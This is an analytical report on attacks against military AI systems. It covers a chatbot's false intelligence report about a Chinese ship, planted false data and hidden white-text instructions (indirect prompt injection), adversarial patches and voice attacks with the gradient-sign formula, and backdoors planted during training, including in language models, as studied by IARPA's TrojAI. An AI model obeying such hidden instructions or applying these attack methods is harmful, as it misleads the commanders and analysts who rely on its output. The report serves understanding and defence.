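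Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* summarizes CNN's findings about an incident that one source said "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot to assess intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest, and it wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report and sent it out. Four sources told CNN that the military moved to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation was due to begin, officials examined the report more closely, found out how the analyst had produced it and called the operation off.

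None of these accounts mentions anyone deceiving the chatbot. A source told CNN that such "hallucinations", false statements that a language model makes up, had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* also attributes the error to a hallucination. On the public evidence, the incident was neither a jailbreak nor a counter-AI attack. But outsiders can't check this fully, because CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying and nobody has published the material the chatbot used.

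Some retellings make two other details look more certain than they are. *The Data Is the Target* says the components were going to Iran, but the detailed summaries of CNN's report give no destination. It is also unknown whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, and no account identifies it as Maven. A former official told CNN that the government's internal tools are mostly copies of commercial products with cosmetic changes.

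The accounts also differ on how the chatbot got its information, which included classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications) and open sources. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* reports that the analyst supplied this mixture. In other accounts, the chatbot combined the material itself. If the chatbot searched the open sources on its own, anyone who could publish a convincing web page might have influenced its answer, whereas if the analyst chose the material, a false page could have had an effect only if he included it.

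Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* points out that decision-makers are used to treating a report in the standard format as reliable. When the analyst used AI a second time, it put the chatbot's guess into that format, so readers had no obvious reason to doubt it. False information planted by an enemy could have reached decision-makers in the same way.

### Four ways to plant false data

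An enemy could feed a running system forged documents, synthetic images, false public reports or hidden instructions. Unlike data poisoning during training, these methods do not change the model.

A forged document can fool a person as well as a model. For example, a government might want American forces to embarrass themselves by boarding an innocent ship. It could forge a manifest that lists parts for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and leave it where American intelligence will find it. A human analyst or a chatbot that relied on the manifest would wrongly conclude that the ship was carrying those parts.

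AI may still make the forger's job easier. An analyst looking at the original document might notice a wrong stamp or an odd signature, but these clues are lost when a model receives only the extracted text. Many systems also use retrieval, in which software searches a large store of documents and gives the model the passages that seem relevant. INSS (2026), an Israeli security research institute, warns in a July memorandum that users of such systems may never see the original manipulation, only a search result or summary that already incorporates it.

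AI-generated images also deceive people if they are good enough. A fake satellite photograph of a missile battery is meant to look real, just as the inflatable tanks of the Second World War were. Breaking Defense (2018) reports that photographs of those tanks helped persuade Hitler that the D-Day landings were a feint. In 1999, Serbian troops put pans of warm water in their decoys to fool NATO's infrared sensors as well. Image generators make fakes cheaper to produce, but the fakes exploit the same trust in pictures. An image altered for an evasion attack exploits the model instead, and belongs with the disguises that armies use against sensors.

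False public reports can fool people too, and intelligence agencies already use AI to read such material. Fortune (2024) described Osiris, a CIA system that summarised public and commercial data for thousands of analysts across 18 American agencies. An enemy could set up twenty news sites that all report the same invented troop movement. A model, like a careless analyst, might mistake these for twenty independent confirmations. The main difference is scale, since software can read far more sites than a person can in the same time.

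The United States could use this method against its rivals. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a Chinese firm claims to have tracked more than 100 American warships and dozens of military aircraft in early 2026 by cross-checking ship and flight data. American officials doubt that such firms can penetrate stealth communications, but some still worry about them. A navy that broadcast false ship positions might mislead the firm's software, along with anyone else who followed the same data.

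Hidden instructions are different because they work on a language model but not on a person. A supply officer who expects the Americans to steal his spreadsheets could add a line in white text telling any AI system to leave a certain brigade out of its summary. A human analyst would either miss the line or find it suspicious. A model might obey it, for the same reason the restaurant-booking agent obeyed white text on a web page. This is indirect prompt injection, and intelligence services are unusually exposed to it because they collect documents their opponents wrote.

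However, an attacker who controls the spreadsheet could simply change the numbers. A false number would mislead both the model and its reader, and the attacker would need no knowledge of AI. If the Americans noticed it, they might take it for a clerical error, whereas a hidden command would reveal the attack. Hidden instructions have a clear advantage only when they change what the model does with other material, for example by making it ignore accurate satellite reports about the brigade.

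CAISI's simulated office assistants and the macOS.Gaslight malware suggest how such an attack might work, but neither involved a military decision-support system. An attacker could practise on publicly available commercial models from Google, OpenAI and xAI, whose models the Pentagon also offers through its AI portal, GenAI.mil. The attacker would still not know what filters the military had added or how it had set up its software.

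Jailbreak research could therefore matter much for only one of these methods, hidden instructions, and only if wording that works when a user types it also works inside a stolen document. Forgers and propagandists need to know what their opponent will believe, which they would not learn from jailbreak papers.

### Whether a person would catch the error

A human reader is supposed to stop false data from causing a bad decision. In the case of the Chinese ship someone did, but only when aircraft were already in the air. People double-check a boarding that could start a war, but they probably would not double-check a false line in one of thousands of routine summaries.

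Defense One (2026) reports that researchers at the Wharton business school found that users spend less and less time checking a language model's answers. The users sometimes relied on the model even when they knew it was wrong, which the researchers called "cognitive surrender". Intelligence analysts may do better because they have more training than ordinary users, but officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was pressuring analysts to produce and share information faster. They also said that the military had no single set of guidelines for using these tools.

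Checking a summary means comparing it with the original documents. This can expose a hallucination or a hidden instruction, because the summary won't match its sources, but a summary of a good forgery will match the forged document. To detect the forgery, the analyst needs a separate source that the enemy could not have written.

### RAND Europe on attacks and strategic stability

A false summary could also harm relations between states. *Adversarial artificial intelligence* (RAND, 29 September 2026) examines how attacks on military AI might affect strategic stability, which broadly means the absence of strong pressures towards war between major powers. The British Foreign Office commissioned the study from RAND Europe, whose researchers worked through five scenarios. The findings therefore describe what attacks could lead to, not how often they happen or succeed.

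They found that vulnerable AI could make British defence less credible to both adversaries and allies. An ally might doubt a British promise of help if it believed an enemy could blind Britain's decision-support systems, even if those systems were sound. A rival could therefore gain something by exaggerating its ability to blind them.

RAND's researchers also warn that a state may not be able to tell an attack from an ordinary malfunction, because AI models sometimes fail without interference. If American forces had boarded the Chinese ship and then found that the report was false, they would have needed to know whether the chatbot had made a mistake or someone had planted the evidence. Beijing would have had to decide whether to believe an American claim that software was to blame. The officials who examined the real report found the error in time, but a hurried inquiry after a clash at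 sea might not have established the cause.

Even a state that knows it was attacked may not know who did it. RAND expects the spread of AI technology to give more groups the means to attack, which makes attribution harder. A government might then retaliate against the wrong country, or hold back when a response would have deterred the next attack.

The most serious danger involves nuclear weapons, because some communications and control systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces. RAND calls this entanglement and concludes that it increases the risk of an accidental attack on nuclear command. An attacker trying only to corrupt data about aircraft might also disrupt a system that carries nuclear orders. The country under attack would see its nuclear communications failing and could fear that a nuclear strike was coming.

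The study suggests that adversarial AI may favour attackers over defenders. This seems less certain for decision-support systems than for commercial chatbots, because an attacker who cannot see a system's output learns little about how to improve the attack. RAND recommends making military systems more robust. It also wants governments to share incident information with allies, set clear red lines and open channels of communication with rivals. More robust software alone would not enable Beijing to judge whether an American mistake was genuine.

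### Whether the vulnerabilities are new

*How NATO can integrate AI to prevail in future algorithmic warfare*, an Atlantic Council study with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist, argues that military AI does not create fundamentally new kinds of vulnerabilities compared with existing cyber risks. The consequences are different, though, because once NATO depends on decision-support systems, interference with their data, models or computers could affect its ability to see, decide and act.

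Forged documents, fake pictures and false news reports support this argument, since armies used all of them long before AI. Hidden instructions fit it less well. A human analyst who finds an enemy's order in a captured document does not carry it out, so this weakness is new to intelligence work. But it is a form of the old computer security problem to which CAISI traced agent hijacking. The Atlantic Council's claim still holds because it compares military AI with cyber risks, not with human analysts. The Council's executive summary lists ways to attack military AI, including stealing model weights, poisoning training data and deceiving sensors, but does not mention instructions hidden in text.

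The Council considers people the most vulnerable part of military AI because they fall for phishing, have biases, and may lose skills as machines take over more of their work. It also warns that, without safety and quality controls, flooding a decision-support system with noisy data could confuse commanders who already have little time to think.

The two studies differ less than their conclusions suggest. The Atlantic Council agrees that foreign interference with complex AI systems may be hard to distinguish from system failure. It argues that the offensive use of AI does not by itself make nuclear war more or less likely, because escalation depends on physical damage and casualties. Participants in its workshop considered how NATO should respond to an imagined drone attack in the Baltic region. They preferred diplomacy and electronic warfare and regarded a nuclear explosion to disable the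 drones' electronics as politically unacceptable. This exercise concerned a deliberate choice, so its result does not contradict RAND's nuclear warning, which concerns an accident.

They disagree mostly about how governments should classify the problem. If attacks on military AI are familiar cyber risks with larger consequences, existing security practice is a good place to start. RAND wants governments to treat these attacks as a risk to strategic stability, which would also involve diplomats. The case of the Chinese ship gives some support to RAND's view. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and there may have been no security flaw to repair, but the false report could still have led to a clash between two nuclear powers.

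RAND recommends recovery plans and fallback options, and the Atlantic Council recommends that NATO keep secondary systems, rehearse their use, and diversify its early warning. The Pentagon has been moving more of its analysis into Maven and retiring older tools. Keeping those tools would help if Maven failed, but a second system that read the same forged manifest would probably make the same mistake.

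## Hiding vehicles and voices from military recognition systems

Military AI systems analyse drone video, radar images and intercepted speech as well as documents. An army can hide from them by changing how its vehicles look or how its radio operators sound, so that a recognition model misclassifies them. Researchers have published thousands of papers on such altered inputs, called adversarial examples, and many make this seem easy. RAND, an American research institute, tested several of the methods. Its report, *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), concludes that attacks meant to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than the academic literature implies.

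### How to compute an adversarial example

An image-recognition model combines the numbers that make up an image with its parameters, a large set of adjustable numbers, to produce a score for each possible label. During training, the developer measures the model's error with a loss function, whose value is high when the model gives a wrong label the highest score. Software calculates how fast the loss would change as each parameter increases, and the list of these rates is called the gradient. The developer then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process many times.

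An attacker can use the same calculation but leave the parameters alone and change the image, in the direction that raises the loss. The simplest version is the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, written as a list of pixel values, y is its correct label, θ is the model's parameters, and J is the loss function. The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel value, how fast the loss would change if that value increased. The sign function keeps only the direction of that change, +1 for a rise and −1 for a fall. The attacker chooses ε, a small number that sets how much each pixel value changes. The result, η, is the pattern of changes, and x + η is the adversarial example.

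Suppose an image has three pixels with brightness 100, 150 and 200, the gradient is +0.4, −0.1 and +0.02, and ε is 2. The signs are +1, −1 and +1, so the altered pixels are 102, 148 and 202. Ignoring the size of each gradient value makes the method fast but not optimal, because the third pixel moves as far as the first even though changing it has much less effect on the model.

Such tiny changes can have a large effect because an image has many pixels. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each small shift raises the score for a wrong label by 0.001, together they raise it by about 3. Goodfellow and his co-authors argue that neural networks behave enough like simple sums for the shifts to add up. One network they tested misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

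A larger ε makes the attack succeed more often but makes the changes easier for a person to see (*A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, 2018). Attackers can get better results by taking several small steps and recalculating the gradient after each one, while keeping every pixel within ε of its original value. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes this refinement and a version for an attacker who wants a particular wrong label. That attacker calculates the loss for the label and moves the pixels in the direction that lowers it.

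The gradient depends on the model's parameters θ, so the attacker needs white-box access to the target, or to a substitute model whose attacks may transfer to the target.

An army can print a patch that changes one region of an enemy's camera image, using any colours, but it can't adjust every pixel. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the patch method by Lee and Kolter that RAND used in its outdoor tests. Software pastes the patch into many images, randomly rotating, resizing, moving and brightening it each time, and adjusts its colours to raise the detector's loss across all of them. The variation is meant to produce a pattern that still works when the camera moves or the light changes.

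### RAND's scenario and its image test

Zhang and colleagues imagined American forces using cameras, radar and intercepted communications to search for a valuable enemy asset. Software sorts the data, and people check what it detects. The enemy wants the software to miss the asset. The researchers assumed that the enemy would have to alter physical objects or its own signals, since an intruder who could edit images inside the American network could also do more damage there.

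The researchers first tested digitally how much an attacker gains from knowing the target. They trained a small neural network on CIFAR-10, a public set of about 60,000 tiny pictures of cars, dogs, ships and seven other kinds of object. The network labelled 73% of unaltered pictures correctly. They then attacked it under different assumptions about how much the attacker knew, using the fast gradient sign method to alter 10,000 pictures it had not been trained on.

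| What the attacker knew | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the parameters (white-box) | 8% |
| The training data and the model's architecture | 10% |
| The training data only | 16% |
| The architecture only | 15% |
| None of these (black-box) | 18% |

The white-box attack left the network slightly less accurate than random guessing among ten equally common labels, which would score 10%. The black-box attack was nearly as damaging. This suggests that keeping a model secret offers limited protection, but RAND's researchers suspected the result partly reflected the dataset. The pictures in CIFAR-10 are so alike that an attacker who gathers their own can train a close copy of the target. When the researchers blurred the attacker's training pictures to make them less like the defender's, accuracy under attack rose only from 18% to 20%.

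They also tested a defence against stolen parameters, in which the military trains several models on separate parts of its data and switches to another if one leaks. Training on less data made the models easier to fool. Each of the three scored only 10 to 12% under the black-box attack, compared with 18% for a single model trained on all the data.

### The Jeep in the desert

In the image test, the attacker could change every pixel. To test printed patches, Hartnett and colleagues drove a Jeep Wrangler around a property in the Californian desert while a photographer shot 22 videos from a drone, mostly from 400 feet. They attached patches to the Jeep and laid others on the ground along its route. They targeted versions of Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector that draws a box around each object and labels it. The versions were trained on different sets of aerial and satellite images.

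When the researchers pasted the patches into images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three models in the main report. In the desert, the patches had an effect only when the drone was below about 100 feet, because the camera could not resolve the pattern from higher up. Even at 100 feet, in the examples Zhang and colleagues published, the patches caused the detectors to mark the Jeep as two objects, which would still show an analyst where to look. Hartnett and colleagues describe the physical attacks as "entirely ineffective".

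A formula in Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, helps explain the effect of height. The number of cells of the pattern that fall within the width of one camera pixel is

ρ = R · g / s

where R is the number of cells across the patch, s is the patch's width in metres, and g is the width of ground that one pixel covers. For a patch two metres wide with 256 cells across, filmed by a camera whose pixels each cover 5.6 centimetres, ρ is about 7. The camera therefore blends about seven cells in each direction into a single colour, and the fine detail disappears. If the drone flies twice as high with the same lens, g doubles and so does ρ.

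RAND's researchers concluded that a patch meant to work against a high-flying aircraft might have to be at least as large as a football field, which would rule out hiding a moving vehicle. That seems too strong as a general claim. The size needed depends on how much ground each pixel covers, and a military camera with a long lens may capture as much detail from 25,000 feet as a cheap drone does from 400. If the image is detailed enough to recognise the vehicle, it may also show a coarse pattern on the roof. But the army hiding the vehicle can't choose the camera's lens, height or angle, and it has to print the patch before it knows any of them.

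The detectors were also poorly suited to the site. None had a category for Jeeps, and the one trained on satellite images often labelled the Jeep a building even without a patch. Hartnett and colleagues argue that real forces will often use models in places unlike those the models were trained for. They acknowledge judging some results by eye and not varying the conditions systematically.

### A patch that works 99 times out of 100

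Zhang and colleagues calculated that even a patch that worked in 99% of video frames would not hide a moving vehicle. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still find the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds on average. Software could then join these sightings to track where the vehicle is going.

The calculation assumes that errors are uncorrelated, meaning that a failure in one frame doesn't make a failure in the next more likely. The chance of the vehicle going undetected for ten seconds, or 300 frames, is then 0.99^300, which is about 5%.

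But successive frames of a video look almost the same, so a patch that works in one will probably work in the next. Failures are more likely to come together, for example when the vehicle turns or drives into shade. A failure rate of 1% could then mean that the detector spots the vehicle for only 36 seconds in an hour. That much concealment might be enough for an army that only needs to move a missile launcher between two hiding places. The example still shows why a high success rate on single images is weak evidence that a patch can hide a vehicle from video.

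### Radar reflectors and altered voices

Synthetic aperture radar can also find vehicles, including at night and through vegetation. It builds an image from radar pulses that a moving aircraft or satellite sends out and receives back. RAND researchers trained a detector to find and name ten types of military vehicle in public radar images. They then simulated placing a corner reflector, a cheap three-sided metal object about a foot wide that shows up as a bright spot, in the middle of each vehicle.

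The reflectors lowered the detector's mean average precision, a measure of how well it finds objects and names them correctly, from 57% to 32%. Reflectors scattered at random across the scene had no effect. After the team retrained the detector on images with reflectors, it scored 56%. The bright spots would also attract attention and might lead the enemy to send a camera or ask a person to look. An army with a suitable transmitter would have no reason to use a trick that fools only software, because it could add false information that misleads people too.

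The voice test compared an attack computed from a model's gradients with simpler ways of spoiling a recording. The target was a public speaker-identification system, and the recordings came from 100 Mandarin speakers. The computed attack, another method by Carlini and Wagner, adds noise that a listener can't hear. In one demonstration, people heard a recording as "we plan on retreating", but a transcription system transcribed it as "continue forward".

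| What the researchers did to the recording | Speakers identified correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 82% |
| Lowered the volume | 75% |
| Added the computed noise | 70% |
| Added static | 56% |
| Lowered the sampling rate, which they call slowing | 32% |

Cutting the sampling rate by 10% significantly reduced recognition accuracy, and a listener would not notice the change. The sender needs no knowledge of the enemy's model, whereas Carlini and Wagner's attack requires white-box access. The noise computed for that attack also stopped working when the researchers sent it by radio, because recording and background noise masked it.

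The comparison isn't fair, though, because RAND used the computed attack against a system that identifies speakers, while its designers built it to fool transcription. The researchers confirmed that it could succeed every time against transcription in digital tests. It was also much harder to detect afterwards, since statistical analysis distinguished the slowed, quiet and static-filled recordings from normal speech but mostly failed to distinguish the computed ones. The defender could also weaken the best of the simple tricks by training a speaker-identification model on several sampling rates.

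RAND's researchers repeatedly found that an attacker could do as well or better without adversarial machine learning. Hartnett and colleagues similarly note that a printed patch might make a self-driving car miss a stop sign, but so would a plastic sheet thrown over the sign.

Voice attacks were nonetheless where Zhang and colleagues expected the danger to grow. They describe FAKEBOB, a newer attack that only needs to query the target model. Its developers reported success rates of 70 to 100% when they played the sound through the air and 34 to 68% when they transferred it to other models. But such tests usually take place in a quiet room with the microphone next to the speaker. When RAND's team sent recordings over a small radio, the reception was too noisy for the transcription software to work, even without an attack.

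### Decoys and combined sensors

The study tested only hiding, which is harder than using decoys. A hidden vehicle has to escape detection almost all the time, while a decoy only has to set off the detector often enough to send people to look. On the same assumptions, a pattern that looked like a missile launcher in 1% of frames would raise a false alarm every 3.3 seconds, unless the software ignored such brief sightings. A person who checked the video would see a sheet of coloured paper, but checking would take time. Zhang and colleagues recognise that enough false alarms could overwhelm analysts or make them ignore the system. They also point out that every decoy the analysts expose gives the defender another example to train on.

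They used small public datasets, tested few models and added the radar reflectors only in software, so they present their success rates as illustrations, not as estimates for real military systems.

The researchers' best argument against patches may be that armies use several sensors. A printed patch doesn't change a radar image or a radio signal. But combining sensors is difficult even when nobody is attacking the system. The researchers give the example of a self-driving Uber test car that hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Arizona in 2018. The car had a camera, radar and a laser scanner, and its software changed its classification of her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash. Each time, it discarded its record of her movements, so it failed to predict her path.

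### Printed patches since 2025

In later tests, patches worked somewhat better than in the Jeep test, mainly at short range. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) reports tests of printed patterns filmed from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres, both above RAND's limit of 100 feet (about 30 metres). A sheet of about 1.2 by 0.8 metres on a car's roof cut the detector's confidence that an object was present to between 20% and 75% of its normal value.

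Lowering a detector's confidence hides a car only if the score falls below the detector's reporting threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the car normally scores 0.9, cutting the score to 20% of normal leaves 0.18 and hides the car, but cutting it to 75% leaves 0.68 and the car is still detected. Woo and Lee had white-box access to the detector, a 2018 model called YOLOv3, and the tests involved only three cars. Their table of physical results also cites another publication, so the measurements may be older than the paper.

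In digital tests, strips placed around the car cut the detector's confidence by up to 85.5%, more than a patch on the roof did. In outdoor physical tests, however, the roof patch generally worked better. Woo and Lee suggest this is because the patch moves with the car, while small errors in placing the strips can spoil their effect.

Shrestha and colleagues set themselves stricter conditions. They limited their patterns to colours their printer could reproduce, which they identified by printing and scanning a chart of 216 colours. They also required the pattern to fit on one flat panel of a vehicle. They tested the attack in simulation against a model that labels each pixel of an image as vehicle or background. It succeeded 69% of the time when the camera was almost directly overhead at 19 to 30 metres. At 50 to 63 metres the rate fell to 4%. The attack never succeeded when the camera was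 more than 60 degrees from straight down.

Object detectors, which draw boxes as RAND's did, proved much harder to fool. Covering part of a car with anything can hide it, so the researchers compared every pattern with a control of the same size. For detectors, the control accounted for between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success. The computed pattern never beat the control by more than 2.6 percentage points, even though it was computed partly against one of the detectors. Woo and Lee's digital tests show the same problem to a lesser degree. A random pattern on the roof reduced confidence by 29%, compared with 73% for their best computed pattern.

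Shrestha and colleagues then stuck printed patterns on two die-cast model cars. All 21 tests at the simulated heights failed. The researchers put the upper bound on the true success rate at 13.3%, because at that rate 21 failures in a row would occur about 5% of the time. This bound doesn't rule out the 12.1% success rate they had found in simulation for views from nearly overhead. The tests took place indoors and on a driveway, and the researchers warn against applying the bound to full-size vehicles.

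*In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) reports a more optimistic result, in which a computed camouflage hid every vehicle in a physical test. But the vehicles were 3D-printed models 18 centimetres long, the test used projected images, and there were very few samples.

This evidence leaves intact RAND's main conclusion about hiding from a camera high above, but it weakens the claim that physical patches are entirely ineffective, because a pattern can affect a suitable model at a few tens of metres. An attack drone has to come that close at the end of its flight, but by then the drone or its pilot has already found the target, so a pattern that works only at that range may not help much.

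### Drawing a drone closer

Police in the United States already use drones that automatically follow a person. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on such drones that doesn't involve hiding anything. The drone uses the size of the box that its tracking model draws around the person to keep its distance. If the box shrinks, the drone treats the person as moving away and flies closer.

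The researchers printed a computed pattern on an umbrella. When a person opens the umbrella towards the drone, the tracking model draws too small a box around its target, so the drone moves closer. The box should grow as the drone approaches, but the researchers designed the pattern to keep it small. The person can then catch the drone with a net gun or let it crash into the umbrella.

The researchers tested the umbrella on a drone they had built, with white-box access to its tracking model, and it drew the drone dangerously close in every test. They also attacked three commercial drones, two from DJI and one from HoverAir, without knowing what models these used, and captured or crashed them in demonstrations. An attacker who can buy the same drone can practise on it first, which RAND's imagined enemy could not do.

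This fits the definition of a counter-AI attack, although the attacker could be a smuggler evading a border patrol or someone trying to stop a stalker. The researchers mainly considered drones within 20 metres, a typical distance for following a person, so the attack avoids the range problem that made RAND's patches fail. Each small error also brings the drone closer, which helps the attack further. Military drones that watch from thousands of feet would be much harder to attack this way, and their operators could take control.

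### SABER

The US military has continued to investigate the question RAND studied. In 2025 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the Pentagon, invited proposals for a programme called Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). The programme aims to build a model "red team", a group that attacks its own side's systems to find weaknesses. According to the notice reproduced by GovernmentContracts.us in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the team will use "counter-AI techniques" against autonomous ground and air vehicles that could enter service within one to three years.

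DARPA notes that researchers have usually tested patches, data poisoning and model theft in simulations or well-controlled physical settings, and that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational conditions. This partly supports RAND's scepticism, but DARPA concludes that the risks to battlefield systems are "largely unknown", not that they are small. RAND's tests used public models and a hired drone, so they can't establish how a real military vehicle would perform.

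SABER also addresses a gap in the individual tests. Its manager, Nathaniel Bastian, says in DARPA's account of the programme that researchers haven't fully explored how an adversary could combine different attacks to cause real harm. For example, a patch that fails alone might work after jamming has disabled the radar. RAND's argument about several sensors would then be much weaker.

### Tyres on bombers

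Armies can also try to deceive recognition software without computing anything. The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* includes an August 2023 satellite photograph of a Russian Tu-95 bomber at Engels air base with car tyres on its wings and fuselage. By October 2024, according to DroneXL (2024), bombers at the Olenya base inside the Arctic Circle had up to 20 tyres on each wing.

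Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that when a plane has tyres on its wings, "a lot of computer vision models have difficulty identifying that that's a plane". She thought Russia probably wanted to confuse weapons that match targets against stored images of aircraft, according to The Defense Post's *Russia Covering Warplanes With Tires to Confuse Ukraine Missiles* (2024).

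The War Zone's *Russian Su-34 Strike-Fighter Seen Covered In Tires* suggests that tyres laid on an aircraft break up its heat pattern, which some cruise missiles match against a stored picture. Its *Russia Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Aerial Attack* describes Black Sea Fleet warships with large areas painted black, probably to hide their outlines from the same kind of seeker. If so, the tactic deceives a machine that recognises targets, but these weapons may not use neural networks, so we may learn little from it about attacks on trained models.

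It is also unclear whether the tyres ever saved an aircraft. SlashGear's *Why Do Some Russian Fighter Jets Have Tires On Wings?* says Operation Spider's Web, Ukraine's 2025 drone attack on Russian bomber bases, drew wide attention to the practice, but that isn't evidence that the tyres worked. A pilot watching through a drone's camera would still recognise a bomber with tyres on it.

If a trained model does miss such aircraft, its owner can retrain it on pictures of them, as RAND's researchers did with the radar reflectors. Xataka On points out that Russia could then put something else on the wings. RAND's study treats this as a race and estimates that a software fix takes days to weeks to develop and hours to install. Finding different objects for the wings might take even less time. But the defender first has to notice that the model is missing aircraft, and a successfully hidden aircraft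 triggers no alarm.

### Where the methods came from

The attackers used different kinds of published knowledge, and some needed very little.

| Attack | Knowledge it used | Most realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's altered pictures | The fast gradient sign method | Digital images |
| RAND's patches on the Jeep | Lee and Kolter's patch method, and research on making patterns survive changes of view | Drone video of a real vehicle |
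| RAND's radar reflectors | Ordinary radar engineering | Simulation |
| RAND's computed noise | Carlini and Wagner's work on speech recognition | Digital recordings, with a failed radio test |
| Woo and Lee's patches | Earlier patch research, including ways to keep colours printable | Drone video of real cars |
| Shrestha and colleagues' decals | The same research, plus their own measurements of a printer | Printed decals on model cars |
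| The *FlyTrap* umbrella | Research on attacking tracking models and on transfer | Flights with commercial drones |
| Tyres on Russian bombers | No computed attack, only an idea of what a seeker looks for | Use in war |

These attacks used methods from research on image and speech recognition, much of it older than the chatbots that people now jailbreak, and none of them used jailbreak research.

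Keeping these attacks from a rival would require restricting papers on adversarial patches and similar methods, which defenders also use. DARPA's first notice about SABER, reproduced in GovernmentContracts.us' *Future Program* (2025), lists the fast gradient sign paper first among the research it cites. Zhang and colleagues advise the Pentagon to follow the open literature and test new attacks itself. They couldn't reproduce some of the published attacks they tried, and they suspect that researchers had shown only their best examples.

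## Hidden triggers planted in a model during training

RAND's patches failed on the Jeep partly because the researchers had to find a weakness in a finished detector, and the weakness they found depended on detail too fine for a high camera to capture. A saboteur who can interfere with a detector's training can teach it to overlook any vehicle that carries a certain mark, and can choose a mark large and plain enough to show up from the air. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a programme called TrojAI for several years to work on detecting such backdoors.

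### How training creates a backdoor

Suppose an army trains a classifier on 10,000 photographs, half of tanks and half of lorries. A saboteur adds 100 photographs of tanks with a yellow square on the turret, all labelled "lorry". Training adjusts the model's parameters so that its answers match the labels as closely as possible. The model can match nearly all of them by learning what tanks and lorries look like, and learning to label a tank as a lorry when it has a yellow square.

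The army then tests the model on 1,000 new photographs. None contains a yellow square, and the model labels every one correctly, so the army puts it into service. Once in service, the model labels any tank with a yellow square on its turret as a lorry.

Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, credit the first attack of this kind to *BadNets*, a paper on image classifiers. A simple mark made a model mislabel a stop sign, and such backdoors could survive retraining for a new task.

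A saboteur can sometimes plant a backdoor without using false labels, which might give him away. TrojAI's evaluators built backdoors into models that detect malicious PDF files. They added a chosen combination of features to some harmless files and kept the correct label, "harmless". The models learned to associate the combination with harmless files, so a malicious file with the same features was more likely to pass.

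An attacker who has a finished model can also skip the training data and edit the parameters directly. Reese and colleagues' method, BadEdit, needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts to put a backdoor into a language model. In many cases, the trigger worked nearly every time.

### TrojAI's test models

IARPA announced TrojAI in 2019, and research began in 2020. The programme assumed that a buyer receives a finished model and cannot inspect its training data. According to IARPA's short programme summary, *TrojAI* (2024), the aim was to help engineers identify backdoored systems before deployment. Programme manager Kristopher Reese told AFCEA, a defence and intelligence association, that the researchers had assumed access to a model's parameters.

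NIST and its partners created 19,264 models for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. Teams from companies and universities developed detectors on some of these models and sent the software to NIST, which ran it on models the teams had never seen.

The early image models classified traffic signs that the evaluators had pasted onto street photographs. The trigger was either a coloured polygon on the sign or a colour filter over the whole photograph. Detectors designed to look for a small patch had trouble detecting the filters. The evaluators also put the polygon on other signs without changing their labels, so that a model would learn to misread only one kind of sign. Some triggers worked only in one part of the picture or in one colour.

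Later backdoors did more than change a label. An object detector missed a zebra with a patch on it but detected the rest of the herd. In a simple computer game, an agent that normally avoided lava moved into it when the trigger appeared. A language model answered the user's question correctly and then added an advertisement for a fictional product, sometimes one that was not in its training data.

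### How well the detectors worked

Weight analysis, one of the two main approaches the teams settled on, looks for statistical anomalies in a model's parameters. It is fast because it doesn't require running the model, but it became less effective as models grew.

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For the army's classifier, a detector would search for a small change that makes the model label pictures of tanks as lorries. If a small square does this on almost every picture, the model probably has a backdoor. However, attackers use a similar search to compute adversarial patches. Such a patch can also work on a clean model, so finding one doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

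TrojAI eventually judged detectors mainly by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best results for trigger inversion in each of 17 rounds of testing.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC in each round | Test models per round |
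|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 | 100 to 288 |
| Object detection | 2 | 0.96 and 0.93 | 144 and 185 |
| Smaller language models for single tasks | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 | 360 to 504 |
| Agents in simple games | 2 | 1.00 in both | 238 and 296 |
| Detection of malicious Android apps | 1 | 0.99 | 120 |
| Detection of malicious network traffic | 1 | 0.71 | 48 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 | 12 |

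The perfect score on large language models is weak evidence because the test included only 12 models, and their triggers were easy to find. One trigger was the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". A model trained on it many times would complete the phrase when given only "mercury".

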